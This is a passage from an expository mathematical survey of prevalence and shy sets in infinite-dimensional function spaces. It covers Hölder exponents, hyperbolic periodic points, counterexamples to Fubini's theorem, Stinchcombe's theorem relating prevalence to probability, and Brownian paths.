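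In *How smooth is almost every function in a Sobolev space?* (2006), Fraysse and Jaffard determined the exponents of almost every function in spaces that limit the average size of a function's derivatives. They use an M-dimensional probe and count much as above. In d variables, the bad coefficients at scale 2⁻ʲ lie in about 2^(dj) balls in Rᴹ. The volume of a ball is proportional to the M-th power of its radius, so if M is large enough, the total volume tends to zero as j grows. How large M must be depends on the margin by which the exponent would have to exceed the claimed value. Smaller margins require larger M, so they take a countable intersection over smaller and smaller margins.

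The square-integrable functions on the real line that have a square-integrable derivative form a Sobolev space. For any point x₀ fixed in advance, almost every function in this space has Hölder exponent 1/2 at x₀, the lowest that the space allows. A one-dimensional probe is enough to prove this, because the functions with a higher exponent at x₀ form a proper subspace. Yet almost every function has exponent 1 at Lebesgue almost every point. Its exponents take every value H from 1/2 to 1, and the points with exponent H form a set of fractal dimension 2H − 1.

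The two statements are compatible because the shy set of exceptions changes with x₀, and uncountably many shy sets can have a union that is not shy. If "almost every function" meant probability one under a fixed measure, Fubini's theorem would make the statements incompatible. Fraysse and Jaffard warn that the theorem does not apply to prevalence, so moving "almost every" within a sentence can change what the sentence claims.

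*Traces of functions in Besov spaces in Gibbs environment* (2026) also uses explicit probes to study restrictions of functions of several variables to fewer variables, in a family of spaces related to those of Fraysse and Jaffard. One of its probes has p(d + 1) dimensions, where p is an integer that labels the exceptional set. In effect, this probe cuts a single explicit function into p(d + 1) pieces and rescales each piece independently. The number of pieces is explicit, whereas Fraysse and Jaffard only require M to be large enough.

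### Infinitely many conditions

A point x has period p under a map f if it first returns to itself after p applications of f. For maps of the real line, such a point is hyperbolic if the derivative of the p-fold iterate at x is neither 1 nor −1. The derivative then determines whether nearby points approach the orbit or move away from it. In n dimensions, the point is hyperbolic if the matrix of derivatives of the p-fold iterate at x has no eigenvalue of absolute value 1.

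Hunt and colleagues prove that all periodic points of almost every continuously differentiable map on Rⁿ are hyperbolic. The simplest case is that of points with period 1 (fixed points) on the line, where the functions a + bx form a probe. If x is a fixed point of f(x) + a + bx but is not hyperbolic, then

f′(x) + b = ±1 and a = x − f(x) − bx.

The sets of points x with f′(x) = 1 − b are disjoint for different values of b, so at most countably many of them have positive length. The same holds for the sets with f′(x) = −1 − b. For all other values of b, the possible points x form a set of length zero. The formula for a is a continuously differentiable function of x, which maps sets of length zero to sets of length zero. So for all but countably many b, the set of bad values of a has length zero, and therefore the set of bad pairs (a, b) has area zero.

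An orbit of period p has p points, and a perturbation must be able to change the map's value and derivative at each point independently. On the line, this takes 2p coefficients, the number in a polynomial of degree 2p − 1. Hunt and colleagues show that polynomials of degree at most 2p − 1 in each coordinate are also enough in n dimensions. This gives a probe for each period. Since a countable intersection of prevalent sets is prevalent, all periodic points of almost every map are hyperbolic.

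The dimension of these probes grows without bound as p increases, so the proof does not give a single probe for all periods. Hunt and colleagues note the same difficulty with the theorem that, for almost every infinitely differentiable function f on the line, at most one of the numbers f(x), f′(x), f″(x), ... is zero at any given x. Polynomials of degree at most k form a probe for the statement about the first k derivatives, but Hunt and colleagues say it is unclear whether any probe proves the whole statement directly. The infinite convolution from the previous section still gives a transverse measure, by adding smaller and smaller random polynomials of every degree.

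For this reason, a definition of prevalence should not require a probe. *Invariant Measures for Data-Driven Dynamical System Identification* (2025) defines a Borel set as prevalent if it has a probe. Under this definition, the intersection of two prevalent sets is prevalent, because adding the members of one probe to those of the other gives a probe for the intersection. But infinitely many probes together usually span an infinite-dimensional space, which has no Lebesgue measure. Ott and Yorke treat the probe definition as a preliminary version and allow other measures so that countable intersections of prevalent sets are also prevalent.

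### Agreement and disagreement with residual sets

The nowhere differentiable functions are both residual and prevalent in C([0,1]). *Quelques propriétés génériques en analyse* (Fraysse, Jaffard and Kahane, 2005) collects other cases in which the two notions agree. For example, a typical function defined by a power series on the open unit disc has, in both senses, no analytic extension across any part of the unit circle.

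However, neither notion implies the other. The functions that take a Liouville number at 0 are residual but shy, and Nicolay gives an example of a meager set that is not shy. Let c₀ be the space of sequences that tend to zero, with the largest gap between corresponding entries as the distance. The set of sequences in c₀ without negative entries is closed, and it contains no ball because an arbitrarily small change can make a distant entry negative. The set is therefore meager. For every compact set K in c₀, some sequence z in c₀ is at least as large, entry by entry, as the absolute value of every sequence in K. Adding z to K moves K into the set of non-negative sequences. So every probability measure on a compact set gives some translate of the non-negative sequences probability one, and no such measure is transverse to them.

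Category and prevalence also give different answers to questions that mathematicians asked for their own sake. The Hausdorff dimension of a graph describes how efficiently small sets can cover it. A smooth curve has dimension 1 and a filled square has dimension 2. Mauldin and Williams proved in the 1980s that the continuous functions on [0,1] whose graphs have dimension 1 form a residual set. But Fraser and Hyde proved that almost every continuous function on [0,1] has a graph of dimension 2. *On the Hausdorff dimension of graphs of prevalent continuous functions*, by Bayart and Heurteaux, generalizes this result to functions on other compact sets.

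The residual result follows from the density of piecewise linear functions, whose graphs are easy to cover. For each n, consider the set of functions whose graphs can be covered by open sets whose diameters, each raised to the power 1 + 1/n, add up to less than 1/n. This set is open, since the same cover works for every function close enough to the original one, and dense, since it includes the piecewise linear functions. Every function that belongs to all these sets has a graph of dimension 1. The graph can therefore have dimension 1 even if the function resembles a piecewise linear one only at some very small scales and is rough at others.

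Bayart and Heurteaux instead add a random function with a parameter α between 0 and 1 that controls its roughness. For any starting function, the graph of the sum has dimension at least 2 − α with probability one. Intersecting the resulting prevalent sets over a sequence of α tending to zero shows that the graph of almost every function has dimension 2. In the residual sense, a typical function is nowhere differentiable, yet its graph has the smallest possible dimension. Bayart and Heurteaux consider this "very surprising", since one would expect an irregular function to have a graph of large dimension.

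Fraysse and colleagues report a similar contrast for the image f(K) of a Cantor set K. Kaufman showed that f(K) has length zero for a residual set of continuous functions f on the line, whereas Kahane showed that f(K) contains an interval for almost every f.

### How many periodic points?

The two notions also give very different answers about how fast the number of periodic points grows. Let f be a diffeomorphism (a smooth map with a smooth inverse) of a compact manifold of dimension at least two, such as the surface of a sphere. Artin and Mazur showed that, for a dense set of diffeomorphisms, at most exp(Cn) isolated points return to themselves after n applications of f, where the constant C depends on f.

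Kaloshin proved that for every finite r ≥ 2, the space of r times continuously differentiable diffeomorphisms contains an open set N in which Pₙ(f) can grow arbitrarily fast on a residual subset. Given any sequence of numbers a₁, a₂, a₃, ..., such as aₙ = exp(exp(n)), every map f in some residual subset of N satisfies Pₙ(f) > aₙ for infinitely many n. *Fast growth of the number of periodic points arising from heterodimensional connections* (2018) proves that growth faster than exponential is also generic for a class of infinitely differentiable maps.

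For almost every diffeomorphism, the growth has a limit. Kaloshin and Hunt, in *A stretched exponential bound on the rate of growth*, prove that for every δ > 0 there is a constant C such that

Pₙ(f) ≤ exp(Cn^(1+δ)) for all n.

The bound holds for diffeomorphisms with slightly more than one continuous derivative, so it covers the spaces in Kaloshin's theorem. The maps in a residual subset of his open set N therefore violate a bound that almost every map satisfies.

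The proof makes the earlier theorem about hyperbolic points quantitative. If the derivative at a periodic point is far from having an eigenvalue of absolute value 1, then no other point of the same period can be very close to it, so a compact manifold can contain only a limited number of such points. Kaloshin and Hunt show that, for almost every diffeomorphism, the derivative at every point of period n is at least exp(−Cn^(1+δ)) away from having an eigenvalue of absolute value 1, and the bound on Pₙ(f) follows.

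Diffeomorphisms of a manifold do not form a vector space, so Kaloshin and Hunt must first define how to add a perturbation. They embed the manifold in a Euclidean space, extend the diffeomorphism to a neighbourhood of the manifold and add a small random function there. The resulting map has an invariant manifold close to the original, and the perturbed diffeomorphism is the restriction of the map to this invariant manifold.

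The random function is a power series whose terms of degree k are drawn uniformly from a ball of radius rₖ, for instance τ/k! for a small number τ. This measure has infinitely many independent parameters, so it does not come from a probe. Kaloshin and Hunt say that their method needs all these parameters. If the radii shrank too quickly, the family of perturbations would be essentially finite-dimensional.

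Their theorem only partly solves a problem posed by Arnold, who asked for a proof that the number of isolated periodic points grows at most exponentially "with probability one". The exponent 1 + δ can be as close to 1 as we like, but C depends on δ, so the theorem does not give the bound exp(Cn).

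## What shy sets lack that sets of measure zero have

By Fubini's theorem, if almost every vertical slice of a Borel set in the unit square has length zero, then the set has area zero, and so almost every horizontal slice has length zero too. Christensen found a counterexample to the corresponding statement for shy sets that, in his view, "seems to banish any hope for a reasonable analogue of the Fubini theorem".

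His example uses Fourier series, which express a function on [0, 2π] as a sum of terms a cos nx + b sin nx. Let L² be the space of functions on this interval whose square has a finite integral. Carleson proved in 1966 that the Fourier series of every function in L² converges at Lebesgue almost every point.

Now fix a single point t and consider the function

h(x) = cos(x − t) + ½ cos 2(x − t) + ⅓ cos 3(x − t) + ...

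The function h belongs to L² because the squares of its coefficients have a finite sum, but at x = t its series is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., which diverges. The functions whose series converges at t form a Borel subspace that does not contain h. As with the divergent sums in the previous section, the line through h is therefore a probe, so the Fourier series of almost every function diverges at t.

The Fourier series of every function converges at almost every point, yet at every point the Fourier series of almost every function diverges. So the statement "for almost every f, the series converges at almost every t" is true, but it becomes false if we exchange the two quantifiers. The Hölder exponents in the previous section show the same effect.

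The probe h must depend on t. For any probability distribution μ on L², Carleson's theorem and the ordinary Fubini theorem imply that, for almost every t, the Fourier series of a function drawn from μ converges at t with probability one. A single μ can therefore be used to prove divergence only on a set of points t of measure zero.

The problem does not arise when the slices share a transverse measure. Elekes and Nagy prove that if one measure is transverse to every slice of a Borel set, except for a shy set of slices, then the whole set is shy. This gives a version of Fubini's theorem that Christensen stated and Borwein and Moors later proved. If t ranges over Rⁿ or a circle, a Borel set of pairs (f, t) is shy exactly when, for almost every f, the values of t that put (f, t) in the set have measure zero. "For almost every pair" therefore means "for almost every f, for almost every t", in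 that order.

A proof that treats each outcome x separately can show only that, for every x, almost every utility function has some property at x. It does not follow that even one utility function has the property on a set of outcomes of positive length.

### Sets that contain a translate of every compact set

To prove that a set is not shy, one has to show that no measure is transverse to it. The argument for the non-negative sequences in c₀ works for every Borel set S that contains a translate of every compact set. No probability measure on a compact set K is transverse to S, because some translate of S contains K and so has probability one.

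For the test to work, S need only contain a translate of every compact set of diameter less than some fixed r, because one can always choose a transverse measure supported on a compact set that small. *Independence relations induced by ideals* (2026) calls sets that pass the test "compact catchers" and states that no compact catcher is Haar null.

In the space of all real sequences with the product topology, points converge when each of their entries converges. A point can represent a utility function on outcomes 1, 2, 3, .... Given any infinite pattern of plus and minus signs, let S be the set of sequences whose entries have exactly those signs. S is Borel because it is a countable intersection of open sets.

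Let K be a compact set of sequences. For each n, there is a number bₙ such that the nth entry of every member of K lies between −bₙ and bₙ. Let v be the sequence whose nth entry is bₙ + 1 if the pattern has a plus in place n, and −(bₙ + 1) if it has a minus. Every member of K + v then has the required signs, so S contains a translate of K. Since K was arbitrary, S is not shy.

Two different patterns disagree in some place, so their sets are disjoint. There are uncountably many patterns, by Cantor's diagonal argument, so there are uncountably many disjoint non-shy sets. For example, suppose the status quo has utility zero. Then for any way of marking each outcome as better or worse than the status quo, the utility functions that agree with the marking form a non-shy set. But if we draw each outcome's utility independently from the standard normal distribution, every such set has probability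 zero.

For any sequence of positive numbers b₁, b₂, b₃, ..., however fast it increases, almost every real sequence in the sense of prevalence satisfies |xₙ| > bₙ for all but finitely many n. Elekes, Poór and Vidnyánszky (2020) prove this for sequences of integers in *Haar-Positive Closed Subsets of Haar-Positive Analytic Sets*, and their proof also works for real numbers. Suppose we add to the nth entry of any real sequence a number drawn uniformly from 0 to 2ⁿ(bₙ + 1). The new entry lies between −bₙ and bₙ with probability less than 2/2ⁿ. These probabilities have a finite sum, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma, with probability one this happens for only finitely many n.

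The result about signs depends on the space. In ℓ², the sequences with any given pattern of signs form a shy set. To see this for the all-plus pattern, divide the places into consecutive blocks, with k² places in the kth block. In each block, choose one place at random, independently of the other blocks, and subtract 1/k from the entry there. The squares 1/k² have a finite sum, so the perturbation belongs to ℓ² and always lies in one compact set. If all entries were positive after the subtraction with positive probability, then in all but finitely many blocks the original sequence would exceed 1/k in more than half the places. Each such block would add at least 1/2 to the sum of squares, making it infinite, which is impossible for a sequence in ℓ². Changing the signs of the perturbation proves the result for the other patterns.

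The test also gives a failure of Fubini's theorem that does not need Carleson's theorem. Elekes and Nagy describe it for integer sequences, but it also works for real ones. Let A be the set of pairs of sequences (s, t) such that 0 ≤ sₙ ≤ tₙ for every n. For any fixed t, the set of possible s is either empty or a product of closed intervals, which is compact and therefore shy. But A contains a translate of every compact set of pairs, because adding a suitable fixed sequence to every s makes all the entries non-negative, and adding a large enough one to every t then makes sₙ ≤ tₙ. So A is not shy, even though for every t, the pair (s, t) is in A for almost no s. Fubini's theorem can thus fail in both directions when both variables range over infinite-dimensional spaces.

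### The countable chain condition

A notion of smallness satisfies the countable chain condition if every family of non-small Borel sets with small pairwise intersections is countable. (The name comes from cases where this is equivalent to a condition on the lengths of chains.) The null sets of every σ-finite measure satisfy it, by the same counting argument that ruled out quasi-invariant measures. The meager sets in a Polish space also satisfy it.

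Christensen asked whether every family of disjoint, universally measurable sets that are not Haar null is countable. Dougherty (1994) showed in *Examples of non-shy sets* that many Polish groups that are not locally compact contain uncountable families of this kind. The sets with fixed sign patterns are a version of his example. Solecki (1996) then proved in *On Haar null sets* that such uncountable families exist in every abelian Polish group that is not locally compact. An abelian Polish group therefore satisfies the countable chain condition for Haar-null sets exactly when it is locally compact.

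Solecki's theorem covers ℓ², where the sign patterns do not help. As Elekes and Nagy explain, his construction gives a closed set F and a continuous function from F to the Cantor set such that the preimage of each point contains a translate of every compact set. These preimages are uncountably many disjoint closed sets, none of them shy.

It follows that no σ-finite measure on an infinite-dimensional separable function space has exactly the shy sets as its null sets. In fact, neither collection can contain the other:

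- If every null set of a σ-finite measure were shy, each of Solecki's uncountably many disjoint sets would have positive measure, which is impossible.
- If every shy set were null, every compact set would be null too, but some compact set has positive measure unless the whole measure is zero.

So for every probability measure on such a space, some set of probability zero is not shy, and by a theorem of Stinchcombe, some shy set has probability one.

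Sudakov's theorem also rules out a measure whose null sets are exactly the shy sets, since such a measure would be quasi-invariant. *Some aspects of topological dynamics of Polish groups* (2026) contains a version for groups: a Polish group with a non-trivial quasi-invariant measure must be locally compact. The chain-condition argument also excludes measures whose null sets are only some of the shy sets.

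### Differences and intersections

Some familiar theorems still hold. Steinhaus proved that if a set of real numbers has positive length, the differences between its members include every number in some interval around zero. Similarly, Christensen used an argument involving coin tosses to prove that if a Borel set A in a Polish vector space is not shy, then A − A, the set of all differences between members of A, contains a ball around the origin.

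1. Suppose that A − A contains no such ball. Then one can choose vectors g₁, g₂, g₃, ... outside A − A, with gₙ at distance at most 2⁻ⁿ from zero.
2. Toss a fair coin for each n, and add up those gₙ whose coin lands heads. The sum converges and always lies in one compact set. Since A is not shy, the sum lies in some translate A + v with positive probability.
3. One can approximate this event as closely as one likes by an event that depends on only finitely many tosses. Reversing a much later toss does not change the approximating event. So for some large n, there is a sequence of tosses for which the sum lies in A + v both before and after one reverses toss n.
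4. The two sums differ by exactly gₙ. So gₙ is a difference between two members of A, which contradicts the choice of gₙ.

Elekes and Nagy use this theorem instead of a probe to show that almost every continuous function is monotone on no interval. The difference between two functions that are monotone on an interval I has bounded variation there, meaning its total movement up and down is finite. But every ball around zero in C([0,1]) contains functions whose variation on I is infinite. So the functions that are monotone on I form a shy set, and it is enough to consider the countably many intervals with rational endpoints. Hunt's theorem on nowhere differentiable functions also implies this result, but its proof is much longer.

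Christensen left open whether a similar theorem holds for two sets, namely that if neither A nor B is shy, some translate of A meets B in a set that is not shy. This is true in Rⁿ because a set of positive measure has points around which it almost fills every sufficiently small ball. Translating A to move one of its such points onto one of B's makes the two sets overlap in a set of positive measure.

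In the space of all real sequences, there are two non-shy sets such that every translate of one meets the other in a shy set. Let A be the set of sequences with no positive entries and B the set of sequences with no negative entries. Both contain a translate of every compact set, so neither is shy. For any sequence x, the intersection of A + x with B is the set of sequences z with 0 ≤ zₙ ≤ xₙ for every n, which is compact or empty and therefore shy. Matoušková and Zelený (2003), in *A note on intersections of non-Haar null sets*, showed that every abelian Polish group that is not locally compact contains two such sets.

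Christensen asked whether every ultrafilter on an abelian Polish group contains a set A for which A − A is not dense. An ultrafilter on a space is a collection of subsets that contains exactly one piece of every finite partition of the space and is closed under finite intersections and under passing to larger sets. Christensen thought the question might be unrelated to null sets but considered it fundamental to the theory of abelian topological groups.

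For C([0,1]) the answer is yes. The functions f fall into three sets according to whether the fractional part of f(0) lies in [0, 1/3), [1/3, 2/3) or [2/3, 1). The ultrafilter contains one of these sets, A. If f and g belong to A, then f(0) − g(0) is less than 1/3 away from a whole number, so f − g cannot be close to the constant function 1/2. Hence A − A is not dense. This proof requires a non-constant continuous map from the group to the circle that respects addition. Some abelian Polish groups have no such map, so the proof does not cover all of them.

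### Changes of coordinates

Christensen asked whether a bi-Lipschitz map from one separable Banach space onto another must send shy sets to shy sets, and marked the problem as "very important for applications". A map is bi-Lipschitz if it is one-to-one and neither it nor its inverse stretches distances by more than a fixed factor. In Rⁿ the answer is yes, because such a map increases volumes by at most a constant factor and so sends sets of volume zero to sets of volume zero.

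The problem matters because of the infinite-dimensional versions of Rademacher's theorem, by which a Lipschitz map has a derivative outside a shy set, under suitable conditions on the target space. Suppose that this applies to both f and its inverse. If f preserved shy sets, there would be a point x such that f has a derivative at x and its inverse has one at f(x). These derivatives would be inverses of each other, so the two Banach spaces would be linearly isomorphic. One could then deduce from distances alone that two spaces have the same linear structure.

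In *Not too well differentiable Lipschitz isomorphisms*, Ives and Preiss (2000) constructed bi-Lipschitz maps with derivatives that are not onto, including a map of ℓ² that sends an infinite-dimensional cube affinely into a hyperplane. The hyperplane is shy, but the cube is compact and therefore also shy, so the example does not answer Christensen's question.

Matoušková answered this question in *Lipschitz Images of Haar Null Sets* (2000). In every separable infinite-dimensional Banach space X, there is a closed set A that contains a translate of every compact subset of the unit ball, and a bi-Lipschitz map f of X onto itself such that every line meets f(A) in a set of length zero. By the test above, A is not shy. But f(A) is shy, since every line is a probe for its complement. The inverse of f therefore sends the shy set f(A) to A, which is not shy.

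Whether a claim holds for almost every function depends on how one adds functions, as well as on which functions are close together. A continuous linear change of coordinates with a continuous inverse preserves shyness because it sends translates to translates. A non-linear change of coordinates can turn a set that is not shy into a shy one, even if it changes every distance by at most a fixed factor.

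### Covering shy sets

Every set of measure zero in Rⁿ lies inside a countable intersection of open sets that also has measure zero. For each positive integer k, some open set of measure less than 1/k contains the set, and the intersection of these open sets has measure zero. Mycielski asked in 1992 whether every shy set lies inside a shy countable intersection of open sets.

Elekes and Vidnyánszky proved that every abelian Polish group that is not locally compact has a Borel shy set E that is not contained in any G_δ shy set. They construct E and a compact set C such that every translate of C contains at most one point of E. Any probability measure on C that gives each point probability zero is therefore transverse to E.

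For every probability measure μ on a compact set, the construction of E uses uncountably many translated copies of that compact set, with all the copies for all the measures disjoint. E has at most one point in each copy, chosen by a diagonal argument so that every countable intersection of open sets that contains E has a translate of positive μ-measure. Since this is true for every μ, no such intersection is shy.

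The result also holds for more complicated sets. A Borel set's rank is the number of rounds of complements and countable unions needed to build it from open sets. The ranks run through the countable ordinals, which extend the whole numbers. There are ℵ₁ of them, where ℵ₁ is the smallest uncountable size. For each rank, Elekes and Vidnyánszky find a Borel shy set that lies inside no shy set of that rank. The union of one such set for each rank is not shy, because any shy Borel set containing the union would have some rank and would contain the set chosen for that rank. So there are always ℵ₁ shy sets whose union is not shy. The usual axioms of set theory do not decide whether the same is true for sets of Lebesgue measure zero.

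Some positive results hold for analytic sets, which are the continuous images of Borel sets. Solecki proved that every analytic set that is null in Christensen's sense lies inside a Borel set that is also null. Approximation from inside works better, at least in the group of integer sequences. Elekes and colleagues proved that every analytic set in this group that is not Haar null contains a closed set that is not Haar null, just as every set of positive Lebesgue measure contains a closed set of positive measure. Their proof uses the fact that for every Haar-null set in this group there is a sequence b₁, b₂, b₃, ... such that the random perturbation can have independent entries, with the nth uniform on the whole numbers from 0 to bₙ. Any sequence that is at least as large from some term on also works.

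## Prevalence and probability

Hunt and colleagues begin by asking when a property is "virtually certain to hold". They recommend using prevalence rather than residual sets for results about likelihood, and Ott and Yorke give the same advice. But Stinchcombe (2001) proved in *The gap between probability and prevalence* that for every probability measure on an infinite-dimensional complete metric vector space, some shy set has probability one. So whatever distribution we draw a function from, some property holds for almost every function in the sense of prevalence but has probability zero under that distribution.

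The theorem means that "almost every function has this property" never implies, by itself, that a function drawn from a particular distribution probably has it. Stinchcombe still considers shyness the best available definition of a small set. The theorem doesn't affect the comparison with residual sets, which can have probability zero even on the real line.

### Every distribution sits on a shy set

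When the space V is separable, the theorem follows from facts about compact sets.

1. Let ε > 0. For each k, countably many closed balls of radius 1/k cover V, so finitely many of them together have probability at least 1 − ε/2ᵏ. Let Aₖ be the union of these finitely many balls.
2. The intersection of A₁, A₂, A₃, ... has probability at least 1 − ε. It is closed, and for every k, finitely many balls of radius 1/k cover it. In a complete space, this makes it compact.
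3. Taking ε = 1/n for n = 1, 2, 3, ... gives compact sets Kₙ with probability at least 1 − 1/n. Their union has probability one.
4. Each Kₙ is shy because V has infinitely many dimensions, and a countable union of shy sets is shy.

The first three steps also work in Rⁿ, but the fourth does not.

For any probability distribution on ℓ², some shy subspace has probability one. Let x be a random sequence with the given distribution, and call the sum of its squared terms after place N its tail after N. This tail tends to zero as N grows, so we can choose N₁ < N₂ < N₃ < ... such that the tail after Nₖ exceeds 4⁻ᵏ with probability less than 2⁻ᵏ. By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, with probability one this happens for only finitely many k. So x almost surely belongs to the subspace of sequences whose tails after Nₖ are at most a constant times 4⁻ᵏ. This subspace is Borel and excludes the sequence with 1/k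 in place Nₖ + 1 for each k and zeros elsewhere, so it is a proper Borel subspace and therefore shy.

The same calculation matters in statistics, where a common way to estimate an unknown function is to estimate its first n Fourier coefficients and ignore the rest. This leaves an error equal to the size of the tail. Stinchcombe (2002), in *Some Genericity Analyses in Nonparametric Statistics*, proves that for any rate of convergence, however slow, the functions whose error shrinks at least that fast form a shy set. He extends the result to splines, wavelets, kernel estimators and neural networks. But for every prior distribution on the unknown function, the argument above gives a rate, depending on the prior, that the function achieves with probability one.

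Stinchcombe warns that a set can look small merely because the surrounding space is too large. He imagines a method that works only when a population's mean equals its standard deviation. The method fails for almost every pair of positive values of the mean and standard deviation, but this doesn't matter to a statistician who knows that the two are equal, as they are for exponentially distributed waiting times.

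Stinchcombe argues against trying to avoid the problem by admitting only functions that achieve a given rate, because this smaller space is not complete. A sequence of estimates could get closer and closer together without converging to any admissible function, so one would have to assume from the start that the true function is admissible.

### Lonely points

Stinchcombe's second result limits how close random functions can come to almost every function. Take a sequence of independent draws from one distribution, and fix radii rₙ that tend to zero and sample sizes Nₙ that tend to infinity. Call a point x lonely if, with probability one, the ball of radius rₙ around x contains none of the first Nₙ draws for all but finitely many n. Stinchcombe proves that in a locally convex space almost every point is lonely, however slowly the radii shrink and however quickly the samples grow.

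This is false in d dimensions. Suppose the draws have a continuous, positive density, and take n of them. A ball of radius n^(−1/(2d)) around any point has probability proportional to n^(−1/2), so it contains about a constant times √n of the draws.

The infinite-dimensional proof has to find a random perturbation that makes every starting point lonely. In ℓ², one can construct it as follows.

1. Choose a compact set Fₙ that contains each draw with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ⁿ/Nₙ. All of the first Nₙ draws then lie in Fₙ with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ⁿ. By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, this is almost surely true for all but finitely many n. So x is lonely if it lies within rₙ of Fₙ for only finitely many n.
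2. Finitely many balls of radius rₙ cover Fₙ. Let Wₙ be the finite-dimensional subspace spanned by their centres. Every point within rₙ of Fₙ lies within 2rₙ of Wₙ.
3. Leaving out finitely many n at the start, divide the others into consecutive finite blocks so that rₙ < 2⁻ᵏ/4 throughout the kth block. Let Zₖ be the span of all the Wₙ in that block. Since Zₖ has finitely many dimensions, there are 2ᵏ unit vectors perpendicular to Zₖ and to one another. Pick one of them at random and take a step of length 2⁻ᵏ in its direction.
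4. The end points of any two of these steps are √2·2⁻ᵏ apart, in a direction perpendicular to Zₖ. Two points within 2⁻ᵏ/2 of Zₖ can be at most 2⁻ᵏ apart in such a direction, so at most one of the 2ᵏ steps ends that close to Zₖ. The probability of landing within 2rₙ of Wₙ for some n in the block is therefore at most 2⁻ᵏ.
5. Take one such step for every k, independently. The sum converges and always lies in one compact set. For each k, the starting point plus all the other steps is just another starting point, so the bound in step 4 still holds. These bounds have a finite sum, so the perturbed point is almost surely close to Wₙ for only finitely many n.

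The draws can still come arbitrarily close to every point. If the distribution gives every ball positive probability, then for each x we can choose radii and sample sizes for which the draws keep landing in the shrinking balls around x. But any one choice of radii and sample sizes works for only a shy set of points.

### Brownian paths

A function f on [0,1] is Hölder continuous with exponent α > 0 if there is a number a such that |f(t) − f(s)| ≤ a|t − s|^α for all s and t. The condition is stronger for larger α. Shi (1997), in *Measure-theoretic notions of prevalence*, uses this property to contrast Wiener measure with prevalence. A Brownian path is Hölder continuous with exponent α with probability one if α < 1/2 and with probability zero if α > 1/2.

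The threshold is 1/2 because the path's displacement over a time interval of length h has a normal distribution with standard deviation √h. Divide [0,1] into 2ⁿ equal intervals. If the path satisfies the condition with constant a, then all 2ⁿ displacements are at most a·2^(−nα). The displacements are independent, so the probability of this is at most

(√(2/π) · a · 2^(−n(α − 1/2)))^(2ⁿ),

which tends to zero when α > 1/2.

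If α < 1/2, a single displacement exceeds 2^(−nα) with probability at most 2 exp(−½·2^(n(1 − 2α))). The sum of these bounds over all the intervals and all n is finite, so with probability one, no displacement exceeds 2^(−nα) once n is large enough. Any two nearby times s and t that are fractions with a power of 2 as denominator can be joined using at most two intervals of each length. Adding up the displacements over these intervals gives at most a constant times |t − s|^α, and continuity extends the bound to all other nearby times.

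The function g(x) = 1/(1 − ln x), with g(0) = 0, is continuous on [0,1], but it is not Hölder continuous with any exponent because near zero it is much larger than any positive power of x. The functions that are Hölder continuous with some exponent form a Borel subspace of C([0,1]) that does not contain g, so the line spanned by g is a probe for the complement of this subspace. Almost every continuous function, in the sense of prevalence, is therefore not Hölder continuous with any exponent, even though a Brownian path is Hölder continuous with some exponent with probability one.

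Prevalence and probability can disagree even more sharply about Hölder continuity. As Shi notes, Hunt's work on nowhere differentiable functions shows that for any α between 0 and 1/2, almost every continuous function violates the Hölder condition with exponent α around every point. A Brownian path, however, almost surely satisfies this condition around every point.

A rougher random process would not remove the problem. By the Arzelà–Ascoli theorem, all functions in a compact subset K of C([0,1]) satisfy |f(t) − f(s)| ≤ ω(|t − s|) for a single increasing function ω that tends to zero at zero. The compact sets Kₙ from the proof of Stinchcombe's theorem have such functions ω₁, ω₂, ω₃, .... Their sum, with small enough positive weights, is a single function ω that bounds each ωₙ up to a constant factor. So every random continuous function f has an ω such that, with probability one, |f(t) −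 f(s)| ≤ aω(|t − s|) for some number a. But for any given ω, the functions that satisfy such a bound form a countable union of compact sets and are therefore shy, so almost every continuous function is too irregular to satisfy the bound that f almost surely satisfies, however large a is.

### What a probe implies for priors

A prevalent property holds with probability one after we add a suitable random perturbation to any starting function. Because this is true for every fixed starting function, it is also true when we draw the starting function from any prior, independently of the perturbation.

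For example, adding λg to a Brownian path, with λ uniform between 0 and one billionth, moves the path by at most one billionth, since g is never larger than 1. But the probability that the path is Hölder continuous falls from one to zero. Because the perturbations can be arbitrarily small, every prior has others arbitrarily close to it under which a given prevalent property has probability one, even if its probability under the original prior is zero.

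Probes give a stronger guarantee. If P is a probe for a property and W is a finite-dimensional subspace containing P, then for any function f, the property holds with probability one in the family of functions f + w, with w in W, under every prior on the coefficients of w that has a density. The coefficients of w can be split into those along P and the rest. When the rest are fixed, the definition of a probe implies that the property fails only for a measure-zero set of coefficients along P. By Fubini's theorem, the set of all coefficients for which the property fails also has measure zero. Hunt and colleagues prove the case f = 0 by showing that the functions in W without the property are shy in W, which in finite dimensions means that they have Lebesgue measure zero.

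The cubic polynomials a + bx + cx² + dx³ include the multiples of x, which form a probe for the property f(0) ≠ f(1). Under any prior on (a, b, c, d) with a density, f(0) and f(1) therefore differ with probability one. However, the functions ax(1 − x) + b sin 2πx are all zero at both 0 and 1. This family contains no probe for the property, so the theorem that almost every function has different values at 0 and 1 implies nothing about it.

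Similarly, the polynomials of degree at most 10 form an 11-dimensional space of functions that are differentiable everywhere, although almost every continuous function is differentiable nowhere. Adding the two Weierstrass-type functions that span Hunt's probe gives a 13-dimensional space in which every function except the polynomials is nowhere differentiable. A person who models an unknown function as a polynomial and one who allows for these two extra terms can thus be certain of opposite conclusions about its differentiability.

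The argument also covers some priors on the whole space. Suppose we can write a random function as a combination of the functions spanning the probe plus a remainder. If the coefficients have a density even when we know the remainder, then the property has probability one. For a Brownian path B, for example,

B(t) = tB(1) + (B(t) − tB(1)).

The term in brackets, called a Brownian bridge, is independent of B(1), which has a normal distribution. So if the line through x is a probe for some property, Brownian paths have that property with probability one. A similar decomposition exists for every direction in the Cameron–Martin space of Wiener measure. This space does not contain g, so we cannot use g's probe to conclude that Brownian paths fail to be Hölder continuous.

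How a property is proved prevalent therefore matters. A proof with a simple probe, such as the constants or the multiples of x, applies to many common families. The proof of the Kaloshin–Hunt theorem on periodic points uses a perturbation with infinitely many independent parameters, so it does not give a probability-one result for any finite-dimensional family.

### Lower and upper density

Many interesting sets are neither shy nor prevalent. Hunt and colleagues give each Borel set S two numbers, its lower and upper density:

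ρ₋(S) = sup over μ of [inf over v of μ(S + v)]

ρ₊(S) = inf over μ of [sup over v of μ(S + v)]

Here μ ranges over the compactly supported probability measures and v over all vectors. In the game where a player chooses the distribution of the perturbation and an adversary chooses the starting function, the lower density is the highest probability of landing in S that the player can guarantee, though the guarantee may only be approximate because the supremum need not be attained. The upper density is the lowest upper bound that the player can impose on the probability of landing in S.

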